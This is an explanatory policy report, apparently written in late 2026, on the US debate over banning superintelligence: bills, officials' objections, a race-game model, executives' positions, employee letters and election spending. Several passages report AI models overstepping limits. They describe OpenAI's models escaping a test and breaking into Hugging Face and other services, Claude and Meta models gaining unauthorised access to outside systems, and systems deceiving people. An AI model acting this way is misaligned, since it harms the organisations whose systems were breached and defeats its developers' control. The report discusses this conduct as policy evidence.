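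Khanna's new proposal is milder than the permanent ban he has already co-sponsored, because it is a conditional ban on a particular practice. In September, on the day Sanders urged Trump and Xi to work towards banning superintelligence, Khanna asked only for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". He may think a narrower bill can pass sooner, or want legislators to have several strict options. The new bill could still be almost as disruptive as the old one, because companies already use AI to improve AI and would have to stop, whereas superintelligence is still hypothetical.

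The Democrats most likely to control the relevant committees have asked for less. Mark Warner of Virginia may become chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee. His framework, released in July, would have a federal standards agency test and verify AI models, and would prohibit software designed to bypass their safety controls. Maria Cantwell of Washington is the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, which received both Hawley's bill and Sanders's bill on data centres. Her framework would require developers to report serious incidents promptly, including loss of control over AI agents and "unsafe recursive self-improvement". The word "unsafe" implies she would allow some recursive self-improvement, which El-Sayed would ban.

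Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws and has just won a House seat, also has a milder agenda. He wants independently verified safety standards, fines for companies that violate them and protection for whistleblowers.

Crowell & Moring's article opens by claiming that bipartisan support is emerging for measures ranging from kill switches to bans on superintelligence. Its details support this for kill switches, but its discussion of frontier AI names only Sanders, Casar, El-Sayed and Khanna as supporters of a ban, none of them Republicans. The firm's list of what the Democratic majorities are likely to press for includes "frontier AI model safety" but not prohibition. The firm has some reason to get this right, because its clients pay for forecasts about which laws might affect them.

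Hearings would be an early sign that the party's leaders are taking a ban more seriously. A committee chair can hold a hearing without committing anybody to vote for the bill, and Republicans who are privately worried could ask questions without co-sponsoring it. Sanders is the senior member on the Democratic side of the Senate committee that covers health and labour. If he becomes its chairman, he could call AI executives to testify about what superintelligence would do to workers, even if another committee handled his bill.

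## Why do legislators and officials resist a ban?

Officials who resist a ban on superintelligence mostly say that China would build it anyway. This is a good reason not to stop alone, but it is a weak objection to a ban that also binds China. Others say that the danger is speculative, that AI is too valuable to hold back, or that milder rules would be enough.

Most of these statements date from September 2026, and many were responses to calls for a slowdown or regulation. Someone who rejects a slowdown will probably reject a ban too, but we can't tell which argument would matter most if Congress debated a ban.

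### Would China build it first?

Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said it was "extremely naive and extremely dangerous" to limit American AI and expect China to do the same, according to MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar*. House Speaker Mike Johnson called losing the AI race "a threat to every single American", according to Gulf News' *Trump administration reluctant to slow AI, Democrats see urgent need*. Roll Call reported that Trump told the UN that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

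The full argument goes roughly like this:

1. The first country to build superintelligence will gain a huge advantage over the other.
2. If China keeps going, the United States must keep going too, or China will get that advantage.
3. If China stops, the United States can get the advantage by continuing.
4. So the United States should continue whatever China does.

We can model this as a game in which each country either races or stops. Suppose winning is worth 10 points and losing is worth -10. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, but the race itself subtracts 2 points from each country's score. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters for now.

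| United States | China | Points if superintelligence is safe (US, China) | Points with a 15% chance of catastrophe (US, China) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | Stops | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Races | Stops | 10, −10 | −5, −25 |
| Stops | Races | −10, 10 | −25, −5 |
| Races | Races | −2, −2 | −17, −17 |

If superintelligence is safe, Guthrie is right. Racing gets the United States 10 points instead of 0 if China stops, and −2 instead of −10 if China races. China reasons the same way, so both race and end up worse off than if both had stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

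The last column adds a 15% chance that whoever is racing loses control of the superintelligence, in which case both countries lose 100 points. On average, each country loses 15 points whenever either one races. If China stops, the United States now gets −5 by racing, so it would rather stop too. But if China races, the United States still does better by racing (−17) than by stopping (−25).

So a large enough danger defeats the third step of the argument but not the second. Guthrie can still object to an American ban that doesn't bind China, as the Sanders and Casar bill wouldn't at first, but that objection doesn't apply to a treaty that both countries would keep.

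Casar wants an American pause followed by an "enforceable and verifiable treaty with China". At the conference where Guthrie spoke, he said a pause would show China that the United States was serious. He said it would also slow China down, because Chinese companies train their models on American ones. If he is right about that, stopping alone would harm the United States less than the table suggests. But his plan still depends on China signing before it catches up, and he didn't say how long that would take.

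### When does self-interest favour a moratorium?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) develops a more careful version of this game. It is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at FLI, which campaigns for a ban.

In their model, a country that wins safely gets 1. The loser gets 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage, so if W is 1 the loser gets nothing. If the winner loses control, both countries suffer a cost of C. Racing carries a 15% chance of this, and pausing carries none. If its rival has paused, a country should pause too when:

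C ≥ (W ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1

P is the country's chance of winning if both countries make the same choice. B is how much that chance rises if the country races while its rival pauses. B is smaller when it is less certain that anyone can build superintelligence.

For two equally matched countries with a winner-takes-all prize and the paper's lower level of uncertainty, B equals 1.5 and the formula gives a threshold of about 1.6. If losing control is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, both countries race. A similar formula for a country whose rival is racing gives a threshold of about 8.9. Above that, each country should pause whatever the other does. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each will pause only if it trusts the other to pause too.

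Most people would say that human extinction is more than 1.6 times as bad as beating China is good. But several assumptions affect the result:

- The chance of catastrophe matters most. The paper assumes that a safer race is also a slower one. An official might think instead that racing is both fast and 99% safe. With the same boost of 1.5 and a 1% risk, the threshold rises from 1.6 to about 38. Extinction might still exceed that, but a very bad cyberattack wouldn't.
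- A smaller prize makes pausing easier. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, the threshold falls to about 0.8.
- A lead pulls the two countries apart. If the United States has a 75% chance of winning, its threshold falls to 0.3 while China's rises to 2.9. Trump told the UN that America was ahead "by a lot". In this model, that is a reason for the United States to want a mutual pause and for China to refuse one.
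- The pause isn't permanent. When both countries pause in the model, one of them still wins eventually, and safely. This resembles FLI's conditional ban. The model puts no value on a world where nobody ever builds superintelligence, which is what Sanders and Casar want.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments see losing control as increasingly harmful, so a moratorium may be closer than people assume. They also admit that a country isn't a single rational player. A president who faces an election in two years may worry more about looking weak on China than about a risk that might arise under his successor.

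### Can a law define something that doesn't exist?

Commentators have made this objection more clearly than any legislator has. Ralph Norman, a South Carolina Republican, came fairly close when asked whether Congress should act on AI before the end of the year. "It's too complex a subject," he said (Prior, 2026, *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings As Regulation Debate Erupts*).

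Raus (2026), in *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*, argues that there is no technical, scientific or legal way to tell when a model has become superintelligent. A criminal law has to define what it forbids, so legislators drafting a ban have to list warning signs instead. If existing AI already shows those signs, the law bans existing AI.

Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) makes a strong case that the Sanders and Casar bill would cover existing systems. The bill would prohibit developing, possessing, funding or deploying any system with even one of six "precursor" characteristics. The first is the ability to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it, and the sponsors said in their own press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Casar has promised that "no one is coming to take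 away your ChatGPT", according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026), but it is hard to reconcile that promise with the bill's text. The criminal penalties also cover reckless violations, so an engineer could go to prison without intending to break the law.

The definition of superintelligence has already changed. An early summary defined it as AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). Three weeks later, the sponsors' definition required AI to exceed human performance in most fields. A model that only equalled human accountants, lawyers and programmers would have met the first definition but not the second.

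The best reply is that a law can forbid a practice instead of a level of intelligence. In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" that would target only recursive self-improvement, and he thought it might attract some Republicans. Congress would still have to define recursive self-improvement, which the current bill mentions once without defining. But an inspector could check whether a person had approved each major change to a new model, whereas nobody knows how to check whether the model is smarter than humanity.

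Some people who object to the bill's breadth support regulation. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, wants a federal AI agency and thinks a temporary pause lasting years may be necessary. He still opposes the bill because its ban is permanent and applies only to the United States (Marcus 2026, *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*).

### Could anyone enforce a ban?

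Officials rarely make this argument on its own, though Guthrie's remark about China depends on it. Even supporters of strict rules take it seriously. Casar insists that a treaty must be verifiable, and Khanna has asked for inspections.

Satellites can identify missile silos, but a data centre training a forbidden model may look exactly like one answering people's everyday questions. Better training methods could also let a country build the same model with fewer chips, so a limit on computing power would catch fewer violations over time. A country that cheated successfully might gain a decisive advantage over all the others.

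Enforcement would be easiest inside the United States. Scripps News reported that the Sanders and Casar bill would require any company that builds advanced AI to have a federal charter, and would let regulators examine its models, enter its buildings and question its employees. Abroad, inspectors could at least count specialised chips and large data centres, which are hard to hide.

Sanders compares the task to Ronald Reagan's nuclear negotiations with Mikhail Gorbachev, according to the Los Angeles Times. Their 1987 missile treaty allowed each country to inspect the other's sites. It lasted three decades, until the United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating. A superintelligence treaty that lasted as long would give scientists a lot of time to work on safety.

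In the game, verification seems to matter most when the two countries disagree about the danger. If China believes there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, it expects −5 points from cheating and 0 from complying, so it has no reason to cheat. If it thinks superintelligence is safe, it expects 10 points from cheating, so somebody has to watch it closely. Persuading Chinese leaders of the danger could therefore reduce the need for inspections.

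### Are the gains too large to give up?

Trump told the UN he would not stifle something "bigger than the Industrial Revolution" (Common Dreams). Jimmy Patronis, a Florida Republican, said that AI "is going to cure cancer", though he thought it needed a kill switch. Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, described the AI race as economic, military and moral (Quaggin, 2026, *US officials fear ‘supervillain’ China pulling ahead in AI race*).

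Legislators and officials who resist a ban reason that more capable AI will bring more growth, better medicine and a stronger army. They think a ban on the most capable AI would give up the largest gains to avoid a disaster that may never happen.

A ban on superintelligence would lose only the benefits that superintelligence could provide beyond those of permitted AI. Suppose a permitted system would find a cure for some cancer in 2036 and a superintelligence would find it in 2032. The ban would delay the cure by four years, and patients would die in that time who could have been saved. That would be a terrible loss, but a much smaller one than having no cure. The loss would be greater if the bill also stopped companies from building the less capable system, which is one reason its list of precursors matters so much.

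Unlike the medical gains, the military gains come at a rival's expense. If both countries give up superintelligent weapons, neither falls behind. A treaty could therefore remove most of the military case for building superintelligence, but the medical case would remain. A conditional ban answers that case better than a permanent one, because it delays the medical benefits instead of abandoning them.

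### Is the danger speculative?

Troy Downing, a Montana Republican and former research scientist, said there was "a false sense of urgency" about AI. Prior reports that he was also suspicious of the AI executives asking for regulation. Downing said any of them could stop work in their own companies, so "there's something else going on there". Trump went further and called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX".

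Downing argues that people who truly believed in the danger would already have stopped. This is unconvincing because companies face the same problem as countries. If OpenAI stopped alone, its competitors would continue, and it would give up its business without making anyone much safer. Republicans who think it naive for America to stop alone should easily understand why a company won't.

A better version of the argument would be that nobody has observed a superintelligence, so all estimates of its danger are guesses. That is true, but legislators can't wait for proof, because the proof might be a catastrophe. Practitioners in IST's survey gave a median 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, and few governments would ignore an equal chance of war.

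The summer's incidents made the danger somewhat less speculative. After OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. According to MeriTalk, Meta then acknowledged that one of its models had hacked another company. These incidents show that AI can escape its developers' controls and do damage nobody asked for, but not that it could kill everyone or would want to.

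### Are milder rules enough?

Trump wrote on 14 September, "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026). Others want new laws but not a ban. Jay Obernolte said that his FRONTIER Act would protect Americans from catastrophic risk while keeping the United States "the global leader in AI", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, promoted a bill on AI agents by saying, "This isn't about stopping AI or stifling innovation."

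On this view, hacking and fraud are already crimes, and the government can punish an AI company as it would anyone else. Where the law has gaps, audits and emergency powers can fill them. A ban would then cause a lot of disruption and add very little safety.

This works for damage that people can recover from. If an AI agent steals a hospital's records, a court can fine its developer and make it compensate the patients. But no court could compensate anyone after a catastrophe that killed most of humanity, so that kind of harm from superintelligence has to be prevented. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power could stop a dangerous project before it caused harm, but only if officials had enough warning.

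The milder rules would also have to pass Congress, which has been slow to act on them. Obernolte released a long draft bill in June with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, then split it into 11 bills because as many as eight committees could have claimed jurisdiction over it. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that by 17 September none of the AI bills that the House Science Committee approved in July had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act was in Guthrie's committee and had not had a hearing. Obernolte hoped for a floor vote in December, but Guthrie said that bipartisan guardrails might have to wait until 2027.

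In mid-September, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to pass an even simpler bill, which would have required AI companies to be able to switch off a rogue system. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected and stopped it, according to RedState's *Senate Bill to Stop an AI 'Terminator' Throttled* (2026). Paul said it would be "crazy" to regulate a whole industry in a day. Kennedy said there was "no appetite in my caucus" to do anything. Legislators who oppose a ban because they think milder rules are enough should at least support those rules, but many of Kennedy's colleagues apparently didn't.

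### Which arguments changed after the summer's incidents?

Dismissing the danger as imaginary became harder. More than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the broadcaster MS NOW that they took AI's risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). They were a small share of the party's members in Congress, but they spoke the same week that Trump called those risks a hoax. Obernolte spoke of "warning shots" and worried about "a Chernobyl moment".

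The incidents weren't the only cause of alarm in Congress. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) links the alarm of early September to warnings from Anthropic insiders that AI could end humanity. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, about seven weeks earlier. The attack may have made members more willing to believe the insiders, but we can't separate its effect from that of the warnings.

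Relying on existing law also looked less safe after several companies accidentally broke into other people's systems. The Los Angeles Times reported that by mid-September John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, was working with Democrats on a bill against catastrophic risks. The incidents may have persuaded him that Congress needed to pass a law, but days later RedState reported that he saw no urgency and had accused Democrats of trying to "politicize" the issue.

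The argument about China hardly changed. In June the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the "biggest risk" of AI was China getting ahead. In September Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House's National Economic Council, conceded that rogue AI was a risk but said "the far bigger risk" was an enemy with better AI than "the one we have that can protect us". The incidents arguably strengthened his case, because they showed how well AI can hack and so gave the country a reason to want good AI to defend itself.

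Two practical objections to the bill became stronger. Systems that had already deceived people and broken into computers were good examples of what the bill was meant to forbid, but they also showed that it would apply to existing products. Enforcement also looked harder, because OpenAI acknowledged only later that its models had accessed four services besides Hugging Face. An inspector from another country will struggle to establish what a company's AI did if the company itself can't give a full account.

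The economic argument doesn't seem to have changed, because hacking incidents provide little evidence about how much money AI will make or how many diseases it will cure.

### What incentives do officials have?

Officials may also have reasons they don't mention. A senator can sincerely believe that China would ignore a treaty and also know that AI companies employ people in his state. We can't tell from his incentives whether his argument is right, but they help us predict whether a good rebuttal would change his mind.

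Dependence on AI investment is a plausible reason for resisting a ban, but there is little direct evidence for it. Sanders told the Associated Press that Trump was "mainly concerned about the economic implications of a slowdown", which is an opponent's guess. Governors' actions are better evidence, and they suggest that this incentive has limits. JB Pritzker of Illinois has revoked tax breaks for data centres, and Josh Shapiro's administration in Pennsylvania now attacks "irresponsible" ones. Both governors had wanted the investment but changed course when voters objected strongly enough. *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI development* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026) calls both changes stark reversals.

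The Defense Department clearly wants to use advanced AI with few restrictions. In September it posted a graphic promoting "AI-First" and promising "Americanism, not effective altruism". Effective altruism is a charitable movement, and many of its members worry about AI. Earlier in the year the department clashed with Anthropic over how the military was using the company's AI. None of this shows that the department's wishes have changed any vote in Congress, and a general could want better AI without wanting superintelligence.

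Critics most readily mention donors as the incentive to resist a ban. A columnist wrote in the Los Angeles Times (*This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI*, 2026) that AI money "pours like Niagara Falls into elections". The remark isn't evidence that a donation changed anyone's position on a ban.

Some members admit that they lack expertise. Norman said that you have to understand AI before legislating on it, and Patronis doubted that Congress could tell a new industry what to do. Lack of expertise probably delays all AI laws, including mild ones, but it doesn't explain opposition to a ban very well, because the members who know the most about AI don't support one either. Obernolte, who has a master's degree in AI, wants audits and emergency powers rather than a ban. Downing, the former research scientist, thinks there is no rush. More expert staff might help Congress write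 a better ban without making members more willing to pass it.

There is some evidence that politicians fear looking alarmist or extreme. In August 2026 Axios asked nearly 20 possible Democratic presidential candidates whether they supported Sanders's call for AI companies to stop building machines that humans can't control. Only one answered directly, and about half didn't respond. None endorsed the idea, but almost none criticised it either. Rahm Emanuel, a former mayor of Chicago, came closest to criticising it when he said, "A pause is fine — but then what?" If the candidates thought the idea was foolish, it is odd that so few said so.

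They may also have stayed silent because they feared looking weak on China or losing donations, or because they had not decided. A politician who expects the public mood to change quickly also has a good reason to wait. Sanders, at least, expected people to call him an alarmist, and said at the bill's launch that he would prefer that to being "asleep at the wheel". He is 85 and unlikely to run for president again, so the label hurts him less than it would hurt a senator who hopes to win Ohio in 2028.

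## Where do technology executives, investors and AI researchers stand?

None of the people who run the leading AI companies seems to support a ban on superintelligence. Most say they want AI to advance more slowly, provided their competitors slow down too, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta thinks each company should set its own pace. Some employees of these companies do want a ban. Investors such as Marc Andreessen have funded campaigns against politicians who wrote laws much milder than a ban.

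### The employees' letter

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). One copy lists 1,171 signatories, while the programmer and blogger Willison gives the total as 1,324. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and is now chief scientist of Thinking Machines.

*Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026), a CNN report, says that the signatories urged the US government to slow AI development. Their letter makes a milder request. They ask the government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" that would make a slowdown possible, so someone who hopes never to need a slowdown could still sign. One such tool might be a way to check whether a competitor has secretly started training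 a new model.

The letter asks for an international effort because every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the employees' letter. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). So the letter mostly shows what employees and their bosses could agree on, and some signatories may have wanted something much stricter.

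### What does Amodei want?

Anthropic's chief executive has published the most detailed plan of any company leader. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that he had decided to call for a slowdown because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

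He proposed three steps:

1. Each company would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as its employees. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thinks the pause FLI requested in 2023 made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. Today's models are much more informative, so he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

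Amodei (2026) was blunter at the end of November, when he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits and that companies can build it safely.

The second essay outlines a law for frontier companies that would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successor, except for safety work. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

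If a company finished a new model every six months, a 90-day wait would force its researchers to use an older model for about half of each cycle. That would slow them down, but they could still build a superintelligence eventually.

Under another of Amodei's principles, a qualified agency would set thresholds for what AI models can do, and the government could block any model that exceeded them without matching improvements in safety. If the agency set a threshold just below superintelligence and no company could meet the safety requirement, the result would be much like a conditional ban. But Amodei doesn't suggest any specific thresholds, and a lenient agency could let every model through.

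It is also unclear whether Amodei would accept a pause that bound everyone. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz wants him to answer this directly. Amodei's worry about authoritarian states wouldn't apply if those states had joined the pause. To reject such a pause, he would have to rely on his other two reasons, the benefits of AI and his belief that it can be built safely. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei never explains that belief.

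Casar was also unimpressed, writing, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) is sympathetic to Casar's bill but acknowledges that Amodei's proposal has more explicit limits than those of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI.

### How did the other company leaders respond?

Altman agreed in September that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to let evaluators into OpenAI as well, according to NDTV Profit's *Hit The Brakes* (2026). He also told employees that OpenAI would slow down alongside its rivals, according to The Irish Times' *Gambling with our lives* (2026). That is a real offer, but OpenAI gives up nothing until its rivals accept. Some people at these companies also fear that an agreement to slow down would break antitrust law, which is one reason they want the government involved.

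Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right," but said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would do little about the danger that worries Amodei most, because the models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also supported Amodei's call, according to The Irish Times. He had already proposed an international body to set standards for new AI models.

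Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown, arguing that companies already have good reasons to be careful because customers won't use agents that ignore their instructions and courts can hold companies liable for harm. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model "for several months" without asking anyone else to wait (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*).

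A month earlier, he had written that any policy delaying American models by even a month could seriously damage the country's lead, according to Punto Informatico's *Mark Zuckerberg*. These positions are consistent, because one company can wait while the rest of the American industry moves ahead. But if Meta could lose several months without serious harm, it is harder to believe that one month would be so dangerous for the whole country.

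Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which sells the chips that most of the others depend on. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), he said that safety is an engineering problem rather than a legal one, and that humans can control AI because they build it. The second claim is weak, since OpenAI built the agents that escaped from its test.

| Leader | What he wants | View of a pause or ban | Source |
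|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Legal speed limits, mandatory testing and outside evaluators | Calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" | Amodei |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | A slowdown alongside rivals, and outside evaluators | Has called for pacing, not a ban | The Irish Times; NDTV Profit |
| Elon Musk, xAI | Pacing, possibly by withholding new capabilities from the public | Signed the 2023 pause letter but now doubts that research will slow | Outlook India |
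| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Pacing and an international standards body | Has called for pacing, not a ban | Gold; The Irish Times |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Each company sets its own pace | Rejects even a coordinated slowdown | Mathur |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Better engineering and pressure from customers | Sees little need for a slowdown | ETV Bharat |

Four of the six leaders want some kind of slowdown, which is also the public's most popular choice when pollsters offer a range of speeds. So the gap between these executives and ordinary Americans is fairly small on pacing but much larger on a ban.

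### Do their employees want a ban?

The Associated Press's *It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down'* (2026) quotes two current employees of AI companies who endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI said superintelligence could turn out wonderfully or terribly, and that people shouldn't gamble on which. Swante Scholz, who writes software at Google DeepMind and was speaking for himself, thought the most likely result of the current path was an "existential catastrophe". He said a ban would be a good change "for the foreseeable future", which suggests he might be satisfied with something less permanent than the bill.

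Other employees want a pause. Six people at AI companies told The Irish Times that some workers were urging top executives to stop development until proper safeguards are in place. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Some insiders thought the problem of controlling the most advanced models was fixable, while others said companies should stop training new models entirely.

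We can't tell how common these views are. Employees who talk to journalists are probably more worried than their colleagues. But signing a letter your employer helped write is much easier than endorsing a bill that could dissolve the company, so the short list of named supporters probably understates how many employees would accept a ban.

People can also be very worried about superintelligence without calling for a prohibition. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI do what people intend), puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at above 10%, according to Common Dreams. He still works at Anthropic. If he expects other companies to build the same systems less carefully, he might think resigning would make the danger worse.

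### The investors' case against restrictions

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made the best-known case against slowing AI down in two essays from 2023. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, he argued that machines have no desires and so won't decide to kill anyone, and that established companies use talk of danger to get rules that protect them from competitors. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, he went further, calling it "a form of murder" when people die because AI that could have saved them was held back.

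His argument about desires looks weaker after AI agents attacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. The agents may not have wanted anything in the way a person does, but they still broke into systems that nobody had asked them to attack. A machine that pursues the wrong target can do a lot of damage even if it feels nothing.

The argument about protecting established companies is better, and other founders have repeated it. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, said that rules only the biggest companies could afford to follow would let those companies "close the club behind them", as Freedom Bunker paraphrases him. He also complained that Amodei worries about whether AI will behave well but not about the officials who would have the power to shut it down.

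Amodei's law would exempt smaller companies such as a video start-up, but a start-up trying to catch up with Anthropic would need many lawyers to comply, and Anthropic could benefit from that. This is a reason to be a little suspicious when a company asks for regulation of its own industry. It isn't an argument against a ban on superintelligence, because the companies closest to building it have the most to lose from one. Asking for costly rules and rejecting a ban would make sense if Amodei were mainly trying to block competitors, but he would do the same if he believed everything he says, so his position alone doesn't show which is true.

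### How much did the industry spend on the 2026 elections?

Most of the political spending on AI came from two networks of groups. Leading the Future wants light national regulation instead of stricter state laws. Its donors include Marc Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) puts the network's funding at $125 million. The other network, Public First, supports candidates who want more oversight of AI. Its political arm raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

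NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and that 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two races still undecided at the time. It also reports that Public First spent more than $63 million and that 10 of its 17 candidates won.

The win rates, 85% and 59%, overstate Leading the Future's success because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Most of its candidates in competitive races lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Its worst defeat was in South Carolina, where the Republican senator Darline Graham lost even though Trump had won the state by 18 points. Estimates of how much groups in or close to the network had spent on her range from $4.1 million to $4.8 million.

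Leading the Future's most famous victory came in June, when Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law, lost a Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. The network spent $8 million against him, while Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Many things other than AI money could have decided the race, so his loss doesn't prove that the industry can punish anyone who regulates it, though commentators often treat it as proof.

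The victory may have backfired. Brockman cancelled a second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested, and Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic funder, said in October that he wouldn't give again. By then the industry's money had become a risk for candidates. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the two biggest AI networks had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections.

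A smaller group, Guardrails Alliance, opposes candidates the AI industry supports. It spent over $1 million against each of two such candidates, Jimmy Gomez in California and Aaron Flint in Montana, and both lost. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* reports that the group also spent $300,000 supporting the woman who defeated Gomez.

These totals leave out most of the money that technology billionaires spent. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million in all, mainly to Republicans, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*. Musk spent more than $445 million on the elections. These donors also care about taxes, cryptocurrency and many other issues, so we can't assume that all of this money was meant to oppose AI regulation.

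Neither of the two main networks, Leading the Future and Public First, campaigned for a ban. The NDTV Profit report describes both as "unabashed promoters of AI", and the laws they fought over mostly require companies to test their systems or disclose information. Legislators considering supporting a ban would therefore have had good reason to expect opposition from Leading the Future and little reason to expect money from Public First.

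The election may have made legislators less afraid of that opposition. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to Joe Biden, said members of Congress would now be "much more frightened" of angering voters than of pro-AI spending. He works for a progressive group and may be too optimistic. Leading the Future doesn't need to win many elections to stop a law. Its spokesman noted after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can block a bill.

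### What do AI researchers say in surveys?

AI researchers as a group seem less keen on slowing down than the public. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose something slower than the current speed, 27% the current speed and 38% something faster.

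The closest thing to a question about a ban is in *Future of AI Research* (2025), a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. In its survey of 475 people, most of them academics, 70% opposed halting research on artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches humans at most tasks) until it can be controlled safely. In FLI's poll of the public the same year, 64% wanted no superhuman AI at least until it is safe.

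Differences between the questions could explain some of this large gap. Human-level AI is a lower threshold than superintelligence, so a halt would affect more of researchers' current work. Academics may also object to a ban on research, even if they would accept a ban on building the finished product.

In a Pew survey published in April 2025, 56% of AI experts and 58% of the public worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than that it would go too far. But 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. So the typical expert seems to think that AI needs stricter rules but is worth building, which is close to Amodei's position.

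Another 2025 survey, by Noemi Dreksler and colleagues, compared 582 AI researchers with 838 members of the American public. It asked about AI with subjective experience (the ability to feel or perceive things), which a superintelligent AI might lack. Both groups were divided on whether anyone should create such AI, but majorities of both wanted developers to introduce safeguards now. This is weak evidence about superintelligence, but it shows that researchers are not always more permissive than the public about building new kinds of AI.

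All four surveys took place before the summer of 2026. Researchers who thought in 2023 that faster progress would be good for humanity may have reconsidered after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* suggest that some have, but without a new survey we don't know how many.

### Why does a liberal industry oppose regulation?

People in the technology industry have tended to vote for Democrats, so we might expect them to welcome regulation. David Broockman, Gregory Ferenstein and Neil Malhotra tested this in *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (2019) by surveying technology entrepreneurs and comparing them with other groups, including wealthy campaign donors.

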